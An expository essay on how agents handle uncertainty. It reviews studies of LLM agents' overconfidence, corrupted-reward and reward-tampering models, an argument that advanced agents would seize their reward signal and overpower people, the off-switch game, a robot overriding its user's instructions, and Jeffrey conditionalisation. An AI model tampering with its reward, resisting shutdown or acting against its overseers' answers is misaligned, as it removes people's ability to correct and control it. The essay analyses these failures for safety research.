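Most of the recent evidence concerns language models' estimates of their own chances of success rather than gauge readings. But an agent that overrates its own work will also make bad bets on it.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three coding agents 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the probability that it worked.

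| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini for estimates before it began work, these averaged 99%. An agent that relied on such an estimate would not be certain, but it would still risk almost 99 to gain 1. At a success rate of 22%, the bet has an expected value of 0.22 − 0.78 × 99 = −77.

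An agent's estimate of its chance of success also depends on when someone asks for it. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work as well, and Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether or not the repair eventually succeeded, so the drop gave little information about the outcome.

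*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that stated confidence exceeded the success rate under all three methods it compares, though it still helped to rank tasks by their likelihood of success. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. A robot would need to correct this kind of stated confidence before using it as its credence.

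Experience of failure helps some models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They ran 512 such series, choosing the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding whether to accept the next. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they learned to decline more contracts.

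### Do they act on the doubts they state?

A credence below 1 protects an agent only if it affects what the agent does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with what is in effect a lopsided bet. A model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. It should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100.

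The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. The table shows results for four of the ten models on a set of very hard exam questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column gives the score each model would have had if a simple program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score from applying the rule |
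|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | about 0 |

A model that reports 67% confidence still answers when a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, as an agent certain of its answer would. At that confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.67 − 33 = −32.33 points. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

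The last column separates this fault from overconfidence. Applying the rule removes most of the loss, so the stated doubts were worth acting on. But even with the rule, Gemini-3-Flash would have scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, because its stated confidence was too high.

Barkan and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. In their contract experiment, models consistently accepted when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined below it, as an expected-utility maximiser would. Barkan and colleagues worked out each model's threshold from its choices, allowing it to vary with the money the model had already made. Every contract had the same payoffs, so the experiment shows that stated confidence predicts decisions when the payoffs stay the same. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that decisions hardly changed when the penalty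 did. For lopsided bets, Wang and colleagues' test matters more, because caution is only useful if it grows with the possible loss.

How often a model abstains also seems to depend on more than its accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each answered about 64% of a set of factual questions correctly. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o did so 72% of the time and Qwen 9%. Both abstained more often when their original answer had been wrong.

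More capable models may do better. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs for some decisions as odds, from 2 to 1 up to 19 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three representative models, came closest to adjusting its confidence threshold as the odds required. The weaker models set the wrong threshold, often because they demanded more confidence when the prompt described the choice as a bet. But these bets risked a small loss for a large gain, so a model should have accepted some of them at probabilities as low as 5%. The results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Terra would turn down a small gain when it is 99% confident and the possible loss is enormous.

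A model's stated probability may also leave out something that influences its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the probability reflected everything the model had gathered about the patient, the diagnosis should not help predict who was ill beyond the probability itself. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis did add some information, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The diagnoses still tended to change as the stated probability rose, and in 9 of the 16 combinations the change was clearly in a consistent direction.

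The cups task shows more directly how an agent can ignore its own doubt. Sin and colleagues had three models that work with both images and text write down, before each action, which answers were still possible. The instructions told the models to wait until the evidence identified one answer. Across the models and tasks, they gave a final answer anyway on between 3% and 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers. An agent that writes that the cylinder may be under cup 2 or cup 4, and then guesses when it could lift another cup, has no false certainty to correct.

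Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model instead of asking for them. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They trained a separate program to read the model's position from its internal activity, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each position. They then measured how much value it lost by not taking the best action given its apparent belief about its position. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though that apparent belief had become less definite. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

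These figures depend on rough estimated values. These values predicted the model's choice among four directions 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from mistaken estimates of what the model was trying to achieve.

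## What happens when an artificial agent is certain of its reward?

An agent can be wrong about the world and also about how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training artificial agents, a person or a program sends the agent a number, called the reward signal, after it acts, and the aim is to make the total as large as possible. Designers intend the signal to match the true reward, the value they care about, but the two can differ. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

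An agent that receives a signal of 1 may be certain that the number was 1. That does no more harm than being certain that a gauge reads "empty". The trouble starts if the agent is also certain that the number equals the true reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum signal. Suppose the signal is 1 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen, where the robot cleans. If the sensor is faulty, standing in the shower really has a value of −1,000, because the robot ruins itself and floods the house. A robot with doubt d about the shower reading values the shower at

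(1 − d) × 1 − d × 1,000,

which is more than 0.9 only if d is below about one in 10,000. A robot that is certain of the signal steps into the shower for an extra 0.1, and would do so however bad the flood might be. It has accepted a lopsided bet on its own reward sensor.

Training can also use the reward signal without giving the finished agent any belief about it. Many training methods make an action more likely if a high number followed it. They treat the number as correct, so errors in the signal also shape the agent's habits. After training, the signal may stop, and the agent may contain nothing that represents reward. The boat probably circled because circling had produced high rewards during training, which doesn't require the boat to have been certain of anything.

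### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues describe an environment by its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C then determines what the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C(s, R(s)).

C leaves the reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew from the start which environment it was in.

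If any pattern of true rewards and any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all environments. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so it can do better in one only by doing worse in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst regret any agent could have. The house robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the signal for cakes is the false one.

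This result places no limit on corruption. Suppose instead that the agent knows only a few states are corrupt, can move freely between states and stay in any of them, and has many states with high true reward to choose from. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent maximising the observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. If n states might be corrupt, its average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 when n is 100.

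More surprisingly, the same is true of an agent that does not trust the signal. This agent has credences about which states are corrupt and maximises expected true reward. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best. But it has no way to rule out an environment in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, while one that looks worthless has a true reward of 1.

This result concerns the worst-case environment. If corruption is rare and unrelated to what the agent wants, going to the state with the highest observed reward is usually sensible. But Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones that attract the agent, because their observed reward is falsely high.

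### Checking one reward against another

The agent in this model learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Its only information about the shower comes from the shower sensor, so nothing contradicts that sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider feedback that lets an agent learn about one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask its owner whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

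Suppose there are two states, A and B, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback an agent receives there. The agent visits both, and the feedback in each gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. If either reward were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both rewards are right. An agent that could observe only A's reward in A and only B's in B would also see a 0 and a 1, but it could rule out only the possibility that A's reward is really 1 and B's is really 0, because then both states would have to be corrupt.

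More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote. A single observation from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, would also be enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that the average regret of an agent maximising expected true reward then shrinks to 0. Doubt about the shower is useful here because the agent can check the shower's reward against observations from other states.

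The proof assumes that the errors come from the place where the agent receives the feedback. If the owner has a mistaken view of showers, she will give the agent the same wrong answer in every room of the house.

### Settling for less than the maximum

Another approach changes how the agent chooses but not what it believes. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable threshold keeps average regret below about 0.06 under the favourable conditions described above, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt. Such an agent could be certain that its signal is accurate and still usually stay out of the shower, because it does not maximise expected utility.

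Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The main comparison was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. The table shows average rewards per step.

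| Agent | Observed, one goal | True, one goal | Observed, four goals | True, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four goals, Q-learning's observed reward was as good as the quantilising agents', but it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Random choice helped most when there were several good tiles. With a single goal and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent received a true reward of 0.05, while an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given about 0.45. Its results also varied widely from run to run, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

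### Changing the reward function

In the 2017 model, the shower always corrupts the signal in the same way, and the agent can only go there or stay away. A more capable agent might rewrite the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter address this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* with a principle called current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in which the agent judges each plan by the reward function it has now. Suppose that function gives 1 for clean dishes and 0 for dirty ones, and the agent considers rewriting it to give 1 whatever happens. The current function still gives 0 to a future with dirty dishes, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

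Judging everything by its present reward function removes the agent's motive to rewrite the function, but not its motive to feed the function false information. If the function scores images from a camera, the agent may still gain by hanging a picture of clean dishes in front of the lens. This approach also does not correct a function that was wrong from the beginning, because the agent treats its present function as settled. If the function leaves out the flood, the agent will not take the flood into account either.

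### Would an advanced agent secure its own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward signal. Their agent must infer its goal from what it observes. An example in Arbital's *Environmental goals* shows the difficulty. The designers want an apricot on a plate, and someone presses a reward button when the agent puts one there. Every past reward has involved both an apricot on the plate and a signal, so the agent can explain its record by supposing that reward depends on either one.

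The agent could test these explanations by triggering the button while the plate is empty. It would then receive a reward, as it should expect if only the signal matters. The agent never receives a reward without a signal, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that getting the reward sent was itself the goal.

The agent can act on this idea without being certain of it. Suppose its credence is 0.2 that reward depends only on the signal and 0.8 that it depends on apricots. On either explanation, it expects serving apricots to yield a reward of 1 a day for 100 days, after which its owners will stop rewarding it. Seizing the button would yield 1 a day for 1,000 days if reward depends only on the signal, and nothing if it depends on apricots. The expected reward is 100 for serving apricots and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for seizing the button, so the agent seizes the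 button even though it thinks this is probably a mistake.

This case is closer to Pascal's Mugging than to the bet on the clock, because a large possible gain outweighs a low credence. An agent certain that reward depends on apricots would leave the button alone. Prodigality is therefore not the only danger, and more doubt about what reward depends on could make this agent more dangerous.

The argument needs several assumptions:

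- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of testing its explanations.
- It does not start with a strong bias against the explanation on which only the signal matters.
- Testing the explanations costs it little.
- Some course of action open to it would secure the signal.
- It could overcome people who tried to stop it.

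The assumption about available actions fails for a program that can only play chess. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* concedes this for simple agents, but adds that an agent with internet access would have many more options. The assumption about bias is also questionable, because a designer might be able to build in a strong preference for explanations about apricots. In the example, the agent would keep serving apricots if its credence in the signal explanation were below 0.1 and it did not run the test.

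Designers could also shorten the agent's horizon. If it counted only the next 100 days, seizing the button would be worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, and serving apricots would still be worth 100. But the agent would also neglect any task that took more than 100 days to produce a reward. Cohen and colleagues call this approach myopia. They discuss it along with imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behaviour, and have concerns about each.

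A more basic objection is that the finished agent may not be pursuing reward at all. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this question and the comparison with evolution that often accompanies it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception because they want sex, company or a career. Training on reward might similarly produce an agent that wants apricots on plates and has no interest in the button. But evolution also supplies counterexamples, such as people who take drugs that produce pleasure without any of the things it usually accompanies.

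A defender of the argument can reply that an agent that uses its rewards to refine its idea of success, and then plans to succeed, will face the same ambiguity whatever its deeper motives. This is true of an agent that plans that way, but it does not show that training will produce one. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter go further and write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on every assumption in the list and on the trained agent pursuing reward.

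### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what its designers want may be able to learn it from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when such an agent would let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but may not know U.

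Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

If the human knows which it is and judges correctly, she allows the action when it is worth +1 and switches the robot off when it is worth −5. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

so the robot gains 0.5 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

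A robot that is certain an action is worth +1 values both acting and deferring at 1. It gains nothing by deferring, so even the slightest penalty for waiting for an answer makes it act. It would make the same choice even if the action could really be worth -1,000,000.

Uncertainty about its reward changes the robot's behavior only because the robot can learn from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward can use the average of the possible rewards and behave the same way. A robot that could only act or switch off would treat this action exactly as if the action were certain to be worth 0.4. For uncertainty to matter, the human's decision must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth 0.2 on average, and the robot would do better to act.

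People make mistakes, of course. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Let the robot's doubt be d, the gain g and the loss L. If acting at once is better than switching off, deferring is better still when

e < dL/(dL + (1 − d)g).

The table applies this to a gain of 1 and a loss of 5.

| Robot's doubt that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human is always right | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
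|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.99 | about 5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.999994 | 0.999999 | about 5 in a million |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of its reward overrides any human who might be wrong, and one that is nearly certain overrides almost everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that we sometimes want this. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider a human who errs more often when less is at stake. In one version of their model, she would allow the action worth +1 about 73% of the time but the one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. Deferring to her would be worth about 0.65, still better than acting.

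Too much doubt is also a problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot has such a strong incentive to ask that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. Even a robot that is certain about what people want may need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that it may lack a crucial fact that the human has, and so be about to do something she knows will be disastrous.

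### Does uncertainty guarantee deference?

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth doubts that uncertainty about human preferences can guarantee that a robot will defer. Neth points out that the proof of this guarantee assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, and learns the human's actual preferences when she answers.

The first two assumptions come from a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser's prospects worse. The theorem fails for some agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, because they may fear misleading evidence enough to avoid all evidence. It also fails for an agent with any doubt, however small, that it will conditionalise correctly, because there is then some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.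 Neth thinks an advanced agent would have this doubt, since exact conditionalising is often too hard to compute and any physical system can malfunction. A proof that uncertain robots defer therefore requires the robot to be certain how it will respond to what it learns.

Neth's other criticism applies even if the robot satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, deferring to it is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 0.9 probability that she wants the hotel, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. But Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading with probability e, deferring is worth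 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 if e is above about 1.2%.

At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still be willing to listen. If Alice said no, his credence that she would like the hotel would fall from 90% to about 16%. But she would gain 45 on average if she did like it and lose only 5 if she did not, so booking would still have an expected value of about +2.8, and Rob would book it against her instructions. Rob can therefore be willing to listen to Alice and still ignore her answer, so his willingness to listen does not guarantee a working off switch.

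The 1.2% figure is low because Alice could lose so little. If she lost 100 on average from an unwanted booking instead of 5, Rob would defer unless her answers were wrong more than about 20% of the time. In general, the robot has a stronger incentive to defer when a mistake would be worse, as long as it gives the mistake enough probability. But Neth is right that deference isn't guaranteed. For any error rate above 0, a sufficiently confident robot will act alone, and whether its confidence is reasonable depends on the credences it started with. Making the robot uncertain was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If they must instead specify the right initial credences about those preferences, that may be just as hard.

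Designers also cannot easily solve this by making the robot certain that people's answers are accurate. Neth argues that a robot that ignored the possibility of deception would do badly at many real tasks. It would also be prodigal about approval, carrying out any action a person said yes to, however bad the outcome would be if she had misspoken.

### Acting as if something were impossible

Designers may sometimes want an agent to ignore a possibility. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) show how to achieve this by changing the agent's reward and leaving its credences as they are. They call the result effective disbelief. If Z, the event that the agent should ignore, happens, the agent receives a fixed reward c, whatever it has done. Otherwise it receives its usual reward.

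The maintenance robot refused the shortcut because it had a credence of 0.001 that the tank was full, in which case taking the shortcut would lose it 10,000. Under the changed reward, the robot gets c if the tank is full, whether or not it takes the shortcut. Taking the shortcut is therefore worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001c, and refusing it is worth 0.001c. Taking it is better by 0.999 whatever c is, so the loss of 10,000 no longer affects the choice. The robot still thinks the tank might be full, but it acts as if it were certain that the tank is empty.

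To see why this works for every choice, let V be the expected reward of a plan given that Z does not happen. The plan's value under the changed reward is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × V.

If the agent cannot affect the probability of Z, the first part is the same for every plan and the second rises with V. The agent therefore chooses the plan with the highest V, as it would if it had credence 0 in Z. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "unriggable" for an event whose probability the agent cannot affect. Without this condition the method fails, because an agent that found c attractive would try to bring Z about.

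In one example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later sells them drinks. Half the customers are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a customer is an adult two-thirds of the time. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of customers, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by 1 for each. The robot earns an average of 0.99 per customer if it gives everyone a wristband, but only about 0.50 if it gives them just to people who look old enough, so it gives them to everyone.

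Armstrong and O'Rourke then make the robot's reward constant unless the human checks, so only checked customers affect its choices. If a customer looks too young, giving a wristband gains 1 with probability one-third and loses 1 with probability two-thirds, for an expected value of −1/3. Withholding it is worth 0, because if the customer is an adult, the sale worth 1 cancels the penalty of 1 for the correction. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, as if the human were always checking.

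The robot has become honest by ignoring what happens to 99% of its customers. Suppose it could serve drinks slightly faster by blocking a fire exit, and the human would clear the exit during a check. If the robot gains 0.01 by doing this when the human checks and loses 10,000 when she does not, it will block the exit. Designers who use effective disbelief deliberately make an agent prodigal about one event, so they need to be sure that nothing important depends on its choices when that event occurs.

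An observer could not distinguish this agent from one with credence 0 in Z by watching it bet or by offering to sell it information about Z. It would pay nothing for the information, because the information could not change which plan it prefers. But its credence in Z is intact and can still respond to evidence. If the designers restore its usual reward, it will immediately start declining lopsided bets again, whereas an agent that has conditionalised on Z being impossible will go on accepting them.

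## How does Jeffrey conditionalisation work?

An agent that conditionalises needs something definite to learn, such as the fact that the maintenance robot's gauge reads "empty". But suppose the display is so dim that the robot sees only a faint shape that looks more like "empty" than "full". The robot should become more confident that the tank is empty, yet there may be no statement about the shape that it can be certain of.

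The philosopher Richard Jeffrey designed his rule for experiences like this. The usual example is a tablecloth glimpsed by candlelight. The glimpse can make you fairly confident that the cloth is green without making you certain of its colour, or of anything else you could put into words.

### Evidence that nobody can state

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You are sure it is one of them, and your credence in each is about 0.5. When you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound gives you good reason to change your mind, but you cannot describe it, and you would not recognise the right description if someone wrote it down.

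Conditionalising on something vaguer, such as the voice having sounded like Gielgud's, leaves out the details that took you to 0.9. You cannot describe those details, and the vaguer description fits a passable imitation as well as a perfect match. Jeffrey likewise says that conditionalising on everything that has just become certain often leaves out too much. He thinks most everyday recognition depends on details people cannot describe, as when they recognise a friend's handwriting or a food by its smell, and he denies that being unable to state their evidence makes them irrational.

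### The rule

Jeffrey conditionalisation starts with a set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true. Experience gives the agent new credences in these alternatives, the input weights, which add up to 1. The rule then determines the agent's new credence in every other proposition. If the alternatives are A₁, A₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the new credence in X is

P_new(X) = w₁ × P_old(X given A₁) + w₂ × P_old(X given A₂) + …

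The robot has two alternatives, "the tank is empty" and "the tank is full". The faint reading moves its credence in the first from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot also wants to know whether the pump that fills the tank is broken. It gives this a probability of 0.8 if the tank is empty and 0.1 if the tank is full. Before the reading, its credence in a broken pump is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

and after the reading it is

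0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. If the robot became certain that the tank was empty, its credence in a broken pump would be 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is its old credence in a broken pump given an empty tank.

The rule works the same way with more alternatives. In an example from Jeffrey's online chapter *Probability*, a pathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour but is still not certain of the diagnosis. Her credences are now 1/3 in islet cell carcinoma, 1/6 in ductal cell carcinoma and 1/2 in a benign tumour. She thinks the patient's chances of surviving five years with these diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. Her credence that the patient will survive that long is therefore 0.4/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.9/2, or about 0.68.

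Softer inputs also let an agent reach credences that it could not reach by conditionalisation. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, considers an agent that has an opinion about only one proposition, p, and starts with a credence of 0.5. Conditionalisation can only leave this credence at 0.5 or move it to 0 or 1, whereas Jeffrey's rule can move it to 0.1. Jeffrey's rule can also reverse a change. If the robot's credence in an empty tank falls from 0.9 back to 0.5, its credence in a broken pump returns to 0.45. However, Voorbraak's definition requires every alternative to have a credence above 0 before the update, since the conditional credences would otherwise be undefined.

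### Why the rule needs rigidity

The rule follows from the laws of probability and one further assumption. Whatever the robot's new credences are, the laws require that

P_new(broken) = P_new(empty) × P_new(broken given empty) + P_new(full) × P_new(broken given full).

The weights supply P_new(empty) and P_new(full), but the robot still needs the two new conditional credences. Jeffrey's rule uses the old ones, 0.8 and 0.1. This is correct only if the experience has not changed them. The assumption that it has not is known as rigidity:

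P_new(X given A) = P_old(X given A), for every proposition X and every alternative A.

Jeffrey points out that his rule gives the right new credences exactly when rigidity holds, and that nothing justifies using it otherwise. In the Shakespeare example, suppose you also think it likely that the reader was in love with the actress Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and unlikely if he is Gielgud. The voice gives you evidence about who is reading but no new evidence about either man's love life, so rigidity holds and your credence that the reader loved her falls.

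Ordinary conditionalisation needs rigidity too, though people rarely mention it. *Probability* shows this with a bag of jelly beans in which half the green ones are lime and half are mint. You take out a bean and see that it is green. Conditionalising on its being green gives you a credence of 1/2 in mint. But you can also see what shade of green it is, and you may know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Your credence in mint should then be 2/3. You are certain that the bean is green, but seeing it has also changed your credence in mint given that it is green. A telegram from a reliable friend that said only "green" would have left that conditional credence unchanged.

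The robot could run into the same trouble. Suppose a failing pump often dims the display, so that a dim display is six times as likely with a broken pump as with a working one, whether the tank is empty or full. The dimness is then evidence about the pump. It raises the credence in a broken pump from 0.8 to 0.96 if the tank is empty, and from 0.1 to 0.4 if it is full. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot's credence in a broken pump should be

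0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.904.

If it uses the old conditional credences, it gets 0.73 and badly underestimates the danger.

One remedy is to use finer alternatives. The robot could give separate weights to an empty tank with a broken pump (0.864), an empty tank with a working one (0.036), a full tank with a broken pump (0.04) and a full tank with a working one (0.06). Rigidity then holds for any question about the tank and the pump. But these weights already include the robot's answer about the pump, so the rule did not help it reach that answer. Jeffrey notes that in a finite model an agent can always satisfy rigidity by dividing the possibilities as finely as possible, but that this amounts to starting from scratch. The rule saves work only when a few coarse alternatives capture everything the experience was about. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that the usual examples,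 such as the tablecloth, use alternatives that are too coarse.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* recommends a less demanding use of the rule, in which an agent updates its credences in particular propositions instead of all its credences at once. If the robot is only updating its credence about the pump, only its conditional credences about the pump have to stay the same.

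### How the information reached the agent

Whether rigidity holds can depend on why the agent received the information it did. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You choose door 1, and the host opens door 3 to show a goat. Suppose the host always opens one of the doors you did not choose, never the one with the car, and picks at random if he can open either. He has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and you should switch. If you conditionalised only on the car not being behind door 3, you would give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

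Conditionalising on what you were told gives the right answer only if you were equally likely to be told it in every situation in which it is true. For example, if the robot's news about the tank comes from a technician who visits only when a pump has failed, the robot should not update as though it had glanced at the gauge. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition rarely holds, and prove that Jeffrey conditionalisation needs a generalised version of it.

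Some information doesn't provide input weights. In a problem from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Judy Benjamin is lost in a region made up of Blue territory and Red territory. Each is divided into a headquarters area and a second area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. This changes one of her conditional credences but doesn't specify how likely she is to be in Red territory. To use Jeffrey's rule, she would have to choose that probability herself.

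A more general method chooses, from the credences that fit the message, those closest to the old ones, as measured by relative entropy. When the message does consist of input weights, this method gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule. In Judy's case, it raises her credence in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, although the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in. Grünwald and Halpern find it more intuitive to leave her credence at 0.5. Even where the two methods give the same result, Jeffrey does not think that closeness justifies his rule, because rigidity already does.

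### Why order matters

Suppose the robot takes two faint readings, one giving an empty tank a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.7. The second weight replaces the first, so if 0.9 comes first, the robot ends with a credence of 0.7 in an empty tank and 0.59 in a broken pump. If 0.7 comes first, it ends with 0.9 in an empty tank and 0.73 in a broken pump. Ordinary conditionalisation does not have this problem, since learning E and then F leaves an agent with the same credences as learning F and then E.

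Order can also matter when the inputs concern different questions. Suppose one input sets the credence that the tank is empty to 0.9, and another sets the credence that the pump is broken to 0.5.

| Order of inputs | Final credence in an empty tank | Final credence in a broken pump |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, then pump | about 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Pump, then tank | 0.9 | about 0.76 |

The last input sets one credence to the value it specifies and also shifts the other, because the state of the tank and the state of the pump are evidence about each other.

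Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013) conclude in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* that an agent should process such inputs together. To do this, the agent needs a weight for every combination of answers, which they call hopeless when there are many observations. Twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, have more than a million combinations.

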